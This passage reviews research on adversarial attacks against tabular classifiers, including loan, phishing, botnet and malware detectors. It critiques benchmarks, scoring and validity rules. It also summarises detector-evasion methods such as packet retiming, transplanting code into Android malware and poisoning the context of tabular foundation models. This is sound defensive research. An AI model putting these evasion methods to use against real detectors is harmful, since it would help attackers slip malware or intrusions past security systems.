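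*Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model for the repair. Such a model learns to remove noise that has been added to real records. The method, CARDIFF, alternates between a few PGD steps, which push the record towards a wrong label, and a few denoising steps, which pull it back towards records like those in the training data. Each denoising step also moves the record slightly in the direction that most reduces Φ, the sum of the squared violations of six loan rules.

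| Attack on loan data | Accuracy under attack | Average violation Φ |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6% | 29.9 |
| CPGD | 51.4% | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8% | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8% | 1.8 |

CARDIFF's records come much closer to obeying the rules, but an average violation of 1.8 means that some still break at least one. Dogoulis and colleagues report accuracy and violation separately, so their figures don't show how many records are both valid and misclassified. The accuracy column apparently counts invalid records as successful attacks, because in 2021 plain PGD had not produced a single valid adversarial example on the loan data. Under the CAA study's scoring, a record would fail whether its instalment was wrong by a cent or by $100. CAPGD's average violation of 157.8 is also hard to interpret, because squaring lets a few records with large violations dominate the average. The method also needs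 rules with gradients, so it can't use a list of permitted loan terms unless someone first replaces the list with a smooth approximation.

In 2026, Zeng and colleagues ran an ordinary attack, CAPGD without the constraints, on loan data and got almost no valid successes. Overwriting the instalment after each step gave them 2,071.0 valid successes before they froze any columns, which agrees with the 2024 finding that this repair matters for loans. They have not yet compared their attacks with CAA or MoEvA2, so a longer search might find more.

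Silva and colleagues adapted two black-box attacks from image research, HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack. Without constraints, HopSkipJump put values as high as 247,739 into a category column called "State". The constrained version kept the categories valid and took little extra time. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes an attack similar to CAPGD but simpler. The attack computes its changes on a substitute model and transfers them to the target. The paper advises separating the effect of an optimised attack from a model's sensitivity to ordinary noise, because if random changes of the same size do as much damage, the model is fragile but the attack has added little.

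### What a high success rate leaves open

Simonetto and colleagues set the L2 budget at 0.5 for every dataset without deriving it from what an attacker could do. If all columns run from 0 to 1, this budget lets an attacker move one column by half its range, or 25 columns by a tenth each. The attacker could halve some loan amounts but couldn't change any loan's purpose, because switching a category would exceed the budget. The budget is about 7% of the largest possible distance between two loan records in one-hot form, and less than 2% of the largest possible distance between two botnet records.

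The choice of budget can change whether a model appears robust. Under CAA, the STG phishing detector kept 81.4% accuracy at a budget of 0.25, 58.0% at 0.5, 16.1% at 1 and 0% at 5. Simonetto and colleagues noted in 2021 that an attack with a large enough budget can turn the record into an ordinary member of the other class. In that case, a successful attack no longer shows that the model made a mistake.

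Even at 0.5, nobody checked that the original label still applied. The 2023 paper states that it assumes so. That assumption is reasonable for a botnet flow that still functions, but an applicant who asks for a much smaller loan may be able to repay it. Some of the successful attacks on the loan data could therefore be cases where the model's new prediction was correct.

CAA's headline success rates are also for an attacker who knows the model and all the rules. This is the strongest attacker in the 2023 paper, which lists ten scenarios with decreasing access to the model, the training data and the rules. The weakest attacker knows neither the model nor the rules and has only data similar to the training data. The headline rates are useful for testing whether weaknesses exist, but they overstate what an outsider could achieve at the first attempt.

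No one built the objects that the altered records describe, either. Some columns in the phishing data, such as a page's search ranking, come from outside services, and a phisher can't set them through the web address. It is hard to say who would attack the intensive-care data, because changing a patient's measurements means either falsifying the record or changing the patient's condition, which could also change the outcome.

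The CAA study showed that valid adversarial examples are common for many networks trained on constrained data, and that a purpose-built attack finds them within minutes. It included no image models, so its results can't show whether models for tabular data are more or less vulnerable than image models.

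## How robust current tabular models are under valid attacks

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses CAA, an attack from the same team, to measure the robustness of more than 200 models, and lists the scores on a public leaderboard. It keeps the four datasets and five architectures of the CAA study, so many of the scores for undefended models are repeats and not independent confirmation. It adds a malware dataset, an adversarially trained version of each model (one that also learns from adversarial examples), and versions trained partly on synthetic records.

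Simonetto and colleagues needed public datasets from real applications, with two classes and relations between columns, and found only five. The malware dataset describes 17,584 Windows programs by 24,222 features, such as the libraries a program imports and how often each byte value occurs. It has just seven constraints, but each involves most of the features.

The attack used the CAA study's settings, with an L2 budget of 0.5 and ten gradient steps, then 100 generations of evolutionary search. Invalid results counted as failed attacks. The table gives the lowest and highest percentage scores among the five architectures, without synthetic data.

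| Data | No attack, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 66.4–69.5 | 0.0–53.6 | 0.0–70.3 |
| Phishing | 92.5–94.4 | 8.9–58.0 | 56.2–91.8 |
| Intensive care | 72.3–79.8 | 5.3–60.9 | 45.2–66.6 |
| Botnet | 95.1–97.8 | 0.0–95.3 | 0.2–97.1 |
| Malware | 93–99 | 93–97 | 92–99 |

Four of the five undefended loan models had less than 8% accuracy under attack, and three of the five phishing models had about 10%. In Simonetto and colleagues' results on the loan data, adversarial training raised TabTransformer's robust accuracy from 7.9% to 70.3% but lowered STG's from 53.6% to 12.1%, which contradicts their claim that it improved robust accuracy in all cases.

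They also call the malware models "completely robust", which seems too strong. Import columns usually hold only 0 or 1, and changing a 0 to a 1 is an L2 change of 1, twice the budget. If this dataset's columns work that way, the attacker could not add even one import, although adding an unused import to a program isn't hard. The search also ran no longer than the one that missed nearly every adversarial example for the RLN botnet detector.

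### Detectors that flag everything

The percentages in the table measure recall on the class that an attacker would want to hide, such as phishing pages, botnet flows or loans that went unpaid. Recall is the share of that class that the model catches, so a model can score well by flagging almost every input.

One TabNet loan model, trained adversarially with synthetic loans, has a robust accuracy of 100% because it predicts that every borrower will default. Its accuracy over all loans is 20.1%, the share that did default. Simonetto and colleagues exclude models that collapse like this from their main analysis of synthetic data, but similar cases remain in the table above. Adversarial training raised TabNet's robust accuracy on phishing from 11.0% to 91.8%, the highest among models trained without synthetic data. However, its accuracy over all pages, including harmless ones, fell from 94.6%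 to 70.0%, and 37% of the pages it flagged were harmless. The adversarially trained TabNet for intensive care had a robust accuracy of 58.4% but was right about only 10.4% of patients overall, because it predicted death for nearly everyone.

STG on phishing is a more convincing success. Its robust accuracy rose from 58.0% to 90.0%, while its overall accuracy fell from 92.0% to 86.2%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how harmful false alarms are.

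### Clean accuracy as a guide

With ordinary training, the model that performs best on unaltered data is often not the hardest to fool. Simonetto and colleagues report clean performance as AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random record of the attacked class above a random record of the other. On phishing, all five architectures have AUCs between 0.973 and 0.986. The two with the lowest AUCs, STG and VIME, had 58.0% and 49.5% accuracy under attack, and none of the other three had more than 11%. On botnet traffic, TabNet had the highest AUC, 0.996, but zero accuracy under attack.

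Clean performance did not predict performance under attack. However, the differences in AUC are tiny and there are only five models per dataset, so these results don't establish that higher accuracy makes models less robust. Training data can matter as much as architecture. When RLN was also trained on synthetic phishing records, its clean recall stayed at about 94%, but its robust accuracy, 10.8% without them, rose to 21.9% with records from one generator and fell to 3.9% with records from another.

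On the loan data, the correlation between clean and robust performance was 0.15 with ordinary training and 0.76 with adversarial training. The higher correlation is less informative if both figures are recall, the share of unpaid loans a model catches, as the detailed results suggest. Recall under attack can't exceed clean recall, and the two are nearly equal when most attacks fail. The adversarially trained STG models had clean recall between 16% and 82%, depending on the synthetic data, and each model's robust accuracy was within four points of its clean recall.

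### The comparison with image benchmarks

RobustBench, a public benchmark that Croce and colleagues introduced in 2020, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under a fixed set of attacks. One of its rankings, for CIFAR-10 pictures, has the same budget as TabularBench, an L2 distance of 0.5, but the two budgets aren't comparable because a picture has far more values than a tabular record. Spread evenly, a change of 0.5 moves each of the 47 columns of a loan record by about 7% of its range, compared with less than 1% for each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture.

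The scores also measure different things. RobustBench covers all classes, so a model that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label scores 10%, whereas a model that always predicts one label can score 100% on TabularBench. Most models submitted to RobustBench were built to resist attacks, so its leading scores are best compared with those of adversarially trained tabular models, and the warning about false alarms applies to that comparison.

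A cruder comparison is between undefended image models and undefended tabular models. In the 2020 experiments of Sheatsley and colleagues, the white-box attack fooled the digit and traffic-sign classifiers on 97% to nearly 100% of images. RLN on loans and TabNet on botnet traffic did no better. STG did better, keeping more than half of its correct answers on every dataset, although its phishing detector lost most of that advantage when the attack budget doubled. So some undefended tabular networks are as fragile as undefended image classifiers and others are less fragile, at the budgets tested, which nobody has put on a common scale.

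### Tree ensembles and foundation models

Many deployed systems for tabular data use ensembles of decision trees, such as random forests and XGBoost, instead of neural networks. XGBoost adds trees one at a time, training each to correct the errors of those before it. Tabular foundation models are a newer alternative. They are pretrained on large numbers of synthetic tables and classify a new row without retraining, using labelled rows that the user supplies as context.

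*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* includes both kinds. It covers loans, phishing and intensive care, but not the botnet and malware data, which have more than the 500 columns the foundation models accept. The foundation models' context was limited to 10,000 rows, even for the loan data, which has more than a million. Each cell gives recall in percent before and after CAA.

| Model | Loans | Phishing | Intensive care |
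|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| TabPFNv2 (foundation model) | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL (foundation model) | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |
| STG (neural network) | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |

XGBoost lost more than four fifths of its correct answers on the loan and phishing datasets, about as many as the foundation models. The random forest appeared more robust on both, partly because the attack on it was limited. Only the evolutionary half of CAA works on trees, and it searched for just 100 generations. When the researchers gave the forest adversarial loan records made for VIME, a neural network, under the same rules and budget, its recall fell to 6.5%. The direct attack had therefore missed valid adversarial examples for at least a fifth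 of the loans.

An attacker who can't query a bank's forest could use this method if he had similar data to train his own network on. Against XGBoost on loans, records made for another model did as much damage as the direct attack (10.2% compared with 10.3%). On phishing they did much less, and the most damaging set left XGBoost at 46.6%. STG also resisted such records on loans, where no set brought it below 59.8%.

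The foundation models' scores are probably too high as well. The main results used a search of 100 generations, but on phishing, extending the search from 50 to 200 generations more than halved their robust accuracy. On loans, search length made no meaningful difference.

These models take their examples as input for every prediction, so a defender can change the examples without changing the model. Gradually replacing context rows with adversarial versions raised robust accuracy on loans from 9.9% to 41.2%. The paper reporting this result compares it with 81.5% for an adversarially trained STG, but that comparison makes STG look better than it is. The closest match in TabularBench, an STG model scoring 81.2%, flags about 63% of all loans as likely to go unpaid.

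### Genuine rows and altered rows

The context also gives an attacker a new target. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* compares several ways of attacking it in TabICL and a later version of TabPFN, using two public network-traffic datasets. The most restricted attacker can only choose which genuine, correctly labelled flows enter the context, and picks flows close to the opposite class to try to confuse the model near the class boundary. Filling up to a fifth of a 2,000-row context this way caused no systematic loss of accuracy.

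An attacker who can add their own rows to the training data does far better. Ten such rows, each with a marker pattern and a false "benign" label, made the two models classify as benign 96% and nearly 100% of the malicious flows that carried the same marker. The basic marker sets a few columns to ten standard deviations above average, which a simple range check might catch.

These attacks tamper with the data the model learns from. The paper also tests an ordinary adversarial attack, which changes the flow to be classified. In most settings it does more damage than random noise of the same size, but it treats every column as changeable and enforces no protocol rules. The researchers therefore present the result as a weakness in feature space and don't claim that real traffic could produce the altered rows. The attacker who selected rows used only real traffic and achieved nothing. We can't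 credit validity alone for that failure, because this attacker also couldn't change the labels or the flow being classified.

### The same attack with and without constraints

Running one attack twice against the same model isolates the effect of constraints more cleanly. Silva and colleagues did this with AURORA on a CatBoost model, another tree ensemble, which sorts network flows into benign traffic and three kinds of attack. The model used only four columns: bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, protocol and connection state. It classified 99.3% of the 1,000 test flows correctly before any attack.

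The constrained versions rounded integer features to whole numbers and kept exactly one option active in each categorical feature. Distance combines the change in the numerical columns with the number of altered category entries, so switching a feature from one category to another counts as 2 because it alters two entries.

| Attack | Predictions changed, unconstrained | Distance | Predictions changed, constrained | Distance |
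|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 68.8% | 147.2 | 9.4% | 2.0 |
| HopSkipJump | 81.8% | 147.2 | 42.9% | 4.0 |
| Zeroth Order Optimization | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| A2PM | – | – | 89.2% | 2.05 |

The two successful image attacks were much less effective under the constraints. When the goal was to make malicious flows look benign, both succeeded every time without constraints, but only 12% and 48% of the time with them. These results are weak evidence that constraints protect models, because Silva and colleagues applied the rules only after each attack had finished. A2PM, which uses valid category combinations from the start, changed more predictions than any unconstrained attack. A2PM took a fifth of a second, while HopSkipJump took more than three minutes.

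The paper doesn't report what share of the examples were valid. The constrained attacks are built to produce only examples that obey the rules on types, while most of the examples from the unconstrained HopSkipJump attack broke them. AURORA penalises examples that break these rules when it combines the results into a robustness score from 0 to 100. When only the most effective attack for each goal is counted, the model scored 73 against the unconstrained attacks and 13 against the constrained attacks and A2PM.

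Even the valid examples may not describe possible traffic. A distance of 4.0 means a typical HopSkipJump example switched both the protocol and the connection state. AURORA's threshold for a plausible change is just over 4 here, so an attacker can replace every category in the record without penalty.

Simonetto and colleagues made a similar comparison on a larger scale. They added an attack that ignores the domain's rules and counted its invalid outputs as failed attacks. This attack did not lower the accuracy of any loan model, even the RLN model that CAA reduced to zero. On phishing, relying on it would have led someone to choose the wrong model. RLN looked the most robust of the five undefended networks, with 90.1% accuracy under this attack, while STG scored 59.6%. Under CAA, STG came first with 58.0% and RLN kept only 10.8%.

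### Filtering afterwards or attacking within the rules

Zeng and colleagues built FraudBench around this problem. They score models by PR-AUC, which is high when a model ranks the rare frauds above everything else. A random ranking scores about the share of frauds in the data, which is 0.20 for the loans (where "fraud" means default) and 0.035 for the IEEE-CIS transactions. The table shows results for one undefended neural network under three versions of the same gradient attack.

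| Data | No attack | Rules ignored | Invalid results filtered out | Rules and frozen columns inside the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.306 | 0.105 |
| IEEE-CIS transactions | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.433 | 0.412 |
| Sparkov (simulated card payments) | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.626 | 0.501 |
| CCFD (card payments) | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.598 | no rules to apply |

On the loan data, attacks that satisfied the domain's constraints did as much damage as attacks that ignored them, and left the model ranking loans worse than chance. On IEEE-CIS, the valid attacks had almost no effect. CCFD serves as a control because its publishers anonymized the columns, so nobody could define constraints for them, and filtering out invalid examples changed nothing.

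The filtered column shows why filtering is a poor test. On IEEE-CIS the attack produced no valid records, yet the filtered score equals the clean one, so the filter must in effect have restored the original records. Filtered scores therefore mostly reflect how well a model performed before the attack. This probably also explains a reversal that Zeng and colleagues emphasise. When they ignored the rules, the neural network ranked first of three models on IEEE-CIS under Square Attack, a black-box method, and XGBoost ranked last. After filtering, the order was reversed.

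FraudBench never ran XGBoost alone against an attack with the rules built in, so it adds little to the evidence on trees. Its results do give another reason to be wary of weak attacks. On CCFD, XGBoost scored 0.774 under Square Attack and 0.002 under HopSkipJump. However, HopSkipJump may have made larger changes, because it looks for the nearest record with a different label without a fixed budget.

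### How much of the literature checks validity

Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 studies that propose new attacks, and 44 of them consider to some extent whether the altered records are feasible. That is better than the field's reputation suggests, but the checks are often limited. Twenty-five of the 53 studies enforce no relations between columns, so their attacks could raise a loan amount without changing the instalment. Of the 28 that do, 19 enforce the relations explicitly, usually with rules the researchers wrote by hand. The other nine use methods meant to learn the relations from data, mostly generative models. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a test in which up to 99% of the records from such models broke the rules.

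It is hard to say whether this makes the usual claim that tabular models are highly vulnerable too strong or too weak. Counting impossible records as successes overstates vulnerability, while running an image attack and then discarding the impossible records understates it. Dyrmishi and colleagues suspect that a new attack needs a competitive success rate to get published, which would raise the average reported rate. Only 19 of the 53 studies tested their attack on a defended model. A success rate pooled across all 53 would mix these biases, as well as defended and undefended models, so it would not show how robust any particular model is.

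### Which datasets look more robust

The best-supported explanation for the differences is the overlap between the columns an attacker can change and the columns the model relies on. Zeng and colleagues gave this explanation for their frozen columns, but it is still an inference from a few datasets and depends on their judgment of what a borrower or fraudster can influence.

The number of columns appears to predict robustness even better, but this may mostly reflect how long the attacker searched. In TabularBench, the median robust accuracy of the undefended models is 2.4% for loans (28 columns), 11.0% for phishing (63), 50.3% for intensive care (186) and about 94% for botnet traffic (756) and malware (24,222). A fixed L2 budget is a smaller share of a larger space, and a search of fixed length covers less of it. When the CAA study ran 1,000 generations on the botnet detectors instead of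 100, their median fell to 0.2%, which would put botnet traffic below loans. Search length may also explain most of the apparent benefit of the 360 relations in the botnet dataset.

Robustness shows no pattern with class balance. The botnet and malware models had similar scores in the short search, although botnet flows make up 0.7% of one dataset and malware more than half of the other. A single dominant column could plausibly make a model fragile, as in the 2020 intrusion detectors that classified any flow using IRC as benign. Such columns are common enough that *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* screened for them, and it found one that correctly classified 98.9% of the flows in a dataset by itself. The paper removed that column before running its attacks, so its results don't show how the column would have affected robustness.

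TabularBench, FraudBench and the main study of foundation models all use slightly different versions of the same loan dataset, and in each of them it is among the datasets on which models are least robust. Generalisations from these benchmarks to all tabular data therefore rely heavily on one American lender's records.

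## Network traffic and software: from altered numbers to real objects

The benchmark attacks on loans, phishing pages and botnet flows each produced a row of numbers. To use that row against a working detector, an attacker has to send traffic or build a program from which the detector would compute the same numbers, which isn't always possible.

### One padded packet

Suppose a machine sends ten packets of 100 bytes each over two seconds. The sender then pads one of them with 400 meaningless bytes.

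| Column in the flow record | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Packets | 10 | 10 |
| Total bytes | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Average packet size | 100 | 140 |
| Largest packet | 100 | 500 |
| Standard deviation of packet size | 0 | 120 |
| Bytes per second | 500 | 700 |
| Packets per second | 5 | 5 |

This one change to the traffic altered five columns, and the sender can't choose the five amounts separately. But an attack that edits the record directly can raise the bytes per second without changing the total.

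A rule that links those two columns would catch that record, but other impossible records would still pass. Suppose an attack produces a record of ten packets with 1,400 bytes in total, an average of 140, a smallest packet of 100, a largest of 500 and a standard deviation of 50. The record passes the obvious checks because the average equals the total divided by the count and lies between the smallest and largest values. But if one packet has 500 bytes, the other nine total 900 bytes, and since none can be smaller than 100, each must have exactly 100. The standard deviation must then be 120, not 50, so no ten packets can match the record.

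If padding pushes a packet over the network's size limit, the sender has to split it, which also changes the packet count and the gaps between packets. Many columns describe what the other machine sends back, which an attacker can influence only indirectly.

### Limits on the object

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) formally define what an attack on real objects has to achieve. They write φ for the procedure that turns an object *z*, such as an app or a flow, into the vector *x* that the model reads, so φ(z) = x. For software, φ has no inverse, because many programs produce the same vector and some vectors correspond to no program. φ isn't differentiable either, so an attacker can't follow the model's gradient back to the code and has to search for changes to the program that move the vector roughly where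 they want it.

The framework sorts the limits on such changes into four kinds:

- Available transformations are the changes that the attacker can make to the object. The sender of a flow can pad or delay his own packets but can't rewrite the server's replies.
- Preserved semantics means that the object still does what the attacker needs. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi's team defines this by a set of tests that both versions must pass.
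- Robustness to preprocessing means that the change survives whatever happens before the model sees the object. Some systems compress images, for example, or delete code that a program never uses.
- Plausibility means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it. This is the hardest of the four to test automatically.

An attacker who respects all four will rarely get exactly the vector he wanted. If δ* is the change that an attack on the vector recommends and T is the sequence of changes to the object, the result is

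φ(T(z)) = x + δ* + η

where η stands for the side-effect features, the changes that come along because the object has to remain a working object. If an attack on the padded flow had asked only for a larger maximum packet size, η would contain the changes to the total, the average, the standard deviation and the bytes per second. In software, adding a call to some function also means adding valid parameters and importing the code that the call depends on, and each addition can show up as a feature. Side effects can move the model's score in either direction, and the attacker generally can't calculate them in advance.

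Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on the object can exist only if some change to the vector fools the model while obeying the rules that the limits on the object imply. They also prove that an attack must exist if, given such a change, the attacker can produce every permitted change to the vector exactly. Digital images meet this second condition because an attacker can set each pixel independently. Flow records and programs generally don't, although an attacker may be able to control some of their features exactly and search only for changes to those.

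The first result makes tests on vectors a safe upper bound on the vulnerability of real objects only if the rules on the vector follow from the limits on the object. In that case, if no valid change to the vector fools the model, no real object will. A norm budget usually doesn't follow from those limits, since no protocol or compiler keeps an attacker within an L2 distance of 0.5. A failed attack also doesn't prove that no valid change exists. The botnet detectors were fooled only after 1,000 iterations, so an attack that stopped earlier would have missed the changes that worked.

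### Transplanted code in Android malware

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their framework on DREBIN, a malware detector that inspects Android apps without running them. DREBIN records which components an app contains, such as permissions, web addresses and services, and a linear model adds up their weights. They also attacked Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads the weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. They used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malware. The attacker knew everything about the model.

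The attack took working pieces of code from harmless apps and added them to malicious ones until the model classified those as harmless. It chose each piece by its total effect on the model's score, including estimated side effects. It never removed code, and the added code never ran, so the apps' malicious behavior should have remained intact.

Every app that the attack managed to rebuild fooled the detector, but the software for rewriting apps sometimes crashed. It finished 89.5% of attempts in the easiest setting, where the attacker only had to cross the ordinary detector's decision boundary, and 73.3% in the hardest, where the attacker had to get well past the hardened detector's boundary. The researchers attribute these crashes to bugs in a research prototype and exclude them from their 100% success rate. Most tabular studies would count them as failed attacks, which would give a robust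 accuracy between 10.5% and 26.7%.

The evidence that the altered apps still worked is good but incomplete. The researchers installed and started them on an emulator, a simulated phone, as what they call a basic check that the apps were not broken. They did not test whether the malicious behaviour survived, so that claim depends on how the attack was designed. They still took more care than some earlier researchers. By their account, a previous transplant attack on DREBIN by Yang and colleagues broke most of the apps it changed.

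Android malware and detectors have both changed since 2018, so the success rate is weak evidence about today's products. DREBIN also analyzes apps without running them. Code that never runs would presumably not affect a detector that monitors running apps.

The results for Sec-SVM, the hardened detector, have held up better. Sec-SVM forced the attacker to add more features, which makes it more robust by the usual distance measures. But one piece of transplanted code can add many features at once, and most apps took less than 100 seconds to rewrite. The apps that fooled Sec-SVM were similar in size and complexity to those that fooled the ordinary model. Counting changed features therefore exaggerated how much work the defence created for the attacker. Sec-SVM also caught less of the unaltered malware in the test set, 69% compared with 90% for the ordinary detector.

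### Flow records with better arithmetic

Network researchers have since made their rules for flow records more exact. The 2020 study of NSL-KDD only determined which columns each protocol allows. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also recalculates columns that depend on others. It uses CICIDS2018, a public collection of simulated network traffic, and divides the dataset's 76 feature columns into three groups. The attacker can change five: the packet and byte counts in each direction, and the duration. Formulas then update eight more, such as the average packet size and the bytes per second. The other 63 stay fixed.

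The target detector was a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for guessing a label correctly. Reinforcement learning normally also teaches a system to plan for later rewards. Here, later rewards counted for only a thousandth as much as immediate ones, and each new record was drawn at random, so the detector probably behaves much like an ordinary classifier.

Zhang and colleagues used a white-box attack that was universal, meaning it applied the same change to every malicious flow. They looked for a change so dominant that the model's output for an altered flow would resemble its output for the change alone. They report that their attack fooled the detector more often than four other universal attacks and two that calculate a separate change for each flow.

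The eight formulas don't rule out every impossible record. A flow of eleven packets over ten seconds has an average gap of one second between packets. If the attacker stretches the flow to twelve seconds, the average gap must become 1.2 seconds, but the columns for gaps are among the 63 that stay fixed. The altered record satisfies all the stated formulas, but no traffic could produce it. Two of the five changeable columns also describe packets travelling towards the attacker. The paper suggests that attackers could pad or split packets, inject extra ones or adjust their timing, but the experiment altered only records, so it produced no traffic that could be checked for malicious effect. The attacks that Silva and colleagues ran with AURORA produced no packets either.

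In *NetDiffuser*, Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues (2026) rely less on formulas and more on learning what flows look like. Their method picks out columns that are relatively independent of the rest, then uses a diffusion model, as CARDIFF did for loan records, to make the altered flows resemble genuine ones. In tests on three intrusion datasets and several neural networks, they report a success rate up to 29.93% higher than that of standard gradient attacks, though this figure doesn't show how often the attack succeeded.

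NetDiffuser also evaded two adversarial-example detectors. One detector's AUC was up to 0.534 lower against NetDiffuser than against the gradient attacks. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5, so a drop that large puts the detector below chance even if it had been perfect against the gradient attacks.

The attack alters columns that a program has already computed from recorded packets, although the paper's subtitle refers to "adversarial traffic". Kumar and colleagues give the average gap between forward packets as an example of a column that an attacker might adjust. Changing that column alone would make it inconsistent with the flow's duration or packet count. A record that resembles real data is plausible, which is one of the four requirements in the framework for real objects, but there may be no packets that could produce it.

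### Probing a detector from outside

*Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) describes an attacker who sees neither the model nor its answers. The attacker sends slightly altered traffic and watches for signs that the detector is under heavier load, such as slower responses, dropped packets, and higher processor and memory use. Statistical tests then link these signs to properties of the traffic, which in the experiment were duration, total packets, packets per second and bytes per second.

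Altering these columns reduced a random forest's accuracy from 99.25% to 48% and the share of attacks it detected from 97% to 44%, on the same 2018 traffic dataset that Zhang's team used. The result seems strong for a black-box attack, but there are several reasons to doubt that it would hold on a real network.

An outsider normally can't read the processor load or memory use of the machine that runs a detector. An attacker who can read them has probably broken into that machine or one close to it, and so has much more access than the term "black-box" suggests.

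The altered columns also probably contradict each other. Packets per second is the total number of packets divided by the duration, but the published algorithm adds a fixed amount to each column separately. If a flow of 100 packets over 10 seconds becomes 110 packets over 11 seconds, the rate should stay at 10 packets per second, but the algorithm also raises the rate. The paper mentions injecting the altered traffic into the network without explaining how packets could produce such records, and it reports no test of whether the attacks still did any damage.

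The forest's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, fell from 97% to 48%. Disguising malicious flows can't have caused most of that fall. If only those flows had changed, the number of false alarms would have stayed the same, and precision would have dropped only to about 94%. The experiment must therefore have altered harmless flows too. Because an attacker doesn't control other people's traffic, the fall in the share of attacks caught is the more relevant figure.

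### Moving packets across a boundary

Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026), in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, came closer to real traffic by changing only when packets arrive. Many industrial detectors divide time into windows and calculate a record for each flow in each window. The detectors in this study used two-second windows and records with five columns: the number of packets, the number of bytes, the duration, and the average and standard deviation of the gaps between packets. A packet that arrives slightly earlier or later can land in a different window and change the records for both windows. The paper calls the resulting false picture a "phantom state".

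The attacker knows nothing about the model and sends it no queries, but he has to guess the length of the windows. He moves a packet only if a small shift in time will take it across the nearest window boundary. The shift can't exceed the flow's normal variation in timing or a general limit, which the researchers set at values between 0.1 and 1 second. They then recalculated all five columns from the shifted packets, so the records include the side effects and the columns are always consistent with one another.

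The data came from recordings of two industrial test networks, ToN-IoT and CIC IIoT 2025. For a limit of one second, the table shows the percentage of correctly flagged windows that the detector no longer flagged after the attack.

| Data and type of attack | Random forest | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC IIoT 2025, distributed denial of service | 86.7 | 96.3 | 84.5 |
| CIC IIoT 2025, denial of service | 79.4 | 91.4 | 81.1 |
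| CIC IIoT 2025, malware | 10.4 | 27.8 | 9.8 |
| ToN-IoT, backdoor | 22.5 | 23.5 | 17.0 |
| ToN-IoT, ransomware | 6.1 | 40.7 | 5.6 |
| ToN-IoT, scanning | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| ToN-IoT, distributed denial of service | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Distributed denial of service appears at both ends of the table. In the CIC recordings, the term means a slow attack that ties up a server's connections with occasional packets, so moving one packet can change a window completely. Where the adversarial attack had almost no effect, packets still moved between windows, but the new records also looked malicious.

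The highest rates should be read with care, because moving the only packet out of a window leaves no record for that window, and the study counts this as a success. The packet moves into the next window, where the detector may still flag it. The researchers acknowledge the problem and say they also measured success on the remaining windows alone, but their main table gives a single rate for each case, so readers can't tell how much of the 96.3% comes from empty windows. The study also counts windows instead of whole attacks. If an attack spans ten windows and the detector misses nine, the success rate is 90%, but the tenth window still raises an alarm.

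Ennaji and colleagues shifted the timestamps in recorded traffic but did not resend the packets, so they could not observe how the receiving machine would have reacted to the new timing. They report no test of whether the attacks still worked. The attacks plausibly would, since the packets' contents and order stay the same and a slow attack can tolerate a one-second delay. The paper also describes an attacker who can only delay packets and one who guesses the window length wrongly, but gives no results for either.

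A defender could detect the shifts by comparing expected and observed timing. On the backdoor traffic, a monitor that did this missed 92.2% of the altered traffic when shifts were limited to 0.1 seconds, but only 34.3% when the limit was one second. The attack is therefore easiest to detect at the setting where it works best. Retraining the classifier might not help, according to the paper, because the weakness lies in how the system divides time before passing data to the classifier.

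Validity rules can also be too strict. One of the study's own checks tested whether the columns in each altered window were arithmetically consistent, and between 7.5% and 47.7% of the ransomware windows failed. But the researchers had calculated those columns from actual lists of packets, so the check was probably rejecting records that packets can produce, much as the rules learned in 2021 rejected some genuine NSL-KDD records.

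Ennaji and colleagues review several earlier attacks that also worked on packets. TANTRA, from 2022, learned the timing of harmless traffic from a recording of the target network and retimed an attack's packets to match. It evaded three anomaly detectors 99.99% of the time on average, across eight types of attack. Also in 2022, Tan and colleagues changed packets as the attacker sent them, while predicting the finished flow record. They evaded most of the classifiers they tested at least 64.2% of the time.

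### Whether success on records overstates the threat

Ennaji and colleagues write that the framework for real objects explains why success rates in feature space systematically overestimate what attackers can achieve, and their own experiments give this some support. On the backdoor traffic, they also ran an attack that edited the five columns directly and queried the random forest as it went. This attack succeeded substantially more often than any amount of re-timing, but about 44% to 67% of the windows from attacks of this kind failed the arithmetic check. Even if the check is too strict, many of those records were probably impossible, so someone sending real packets could not achieve the full success rate.

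The Android experiment, by contrast, suggests that an attack on vectors can make a detector look safer than it is. Pierazzi and colleagues estimate that evading Sec-SVM takes more than 50 changed features on average, but an earlier study of Android malware by Grosse and colleagues limited the attacker to 20. With that limit, an attack on vectors would probably have failed to disguise most of the malware that Sec-SVM catches. The attack on real apps had no such limit and succeeded whenever the rewriting software worked. The "completely robust" malware models in TabularBench may have scored well because of the same kind of limit.

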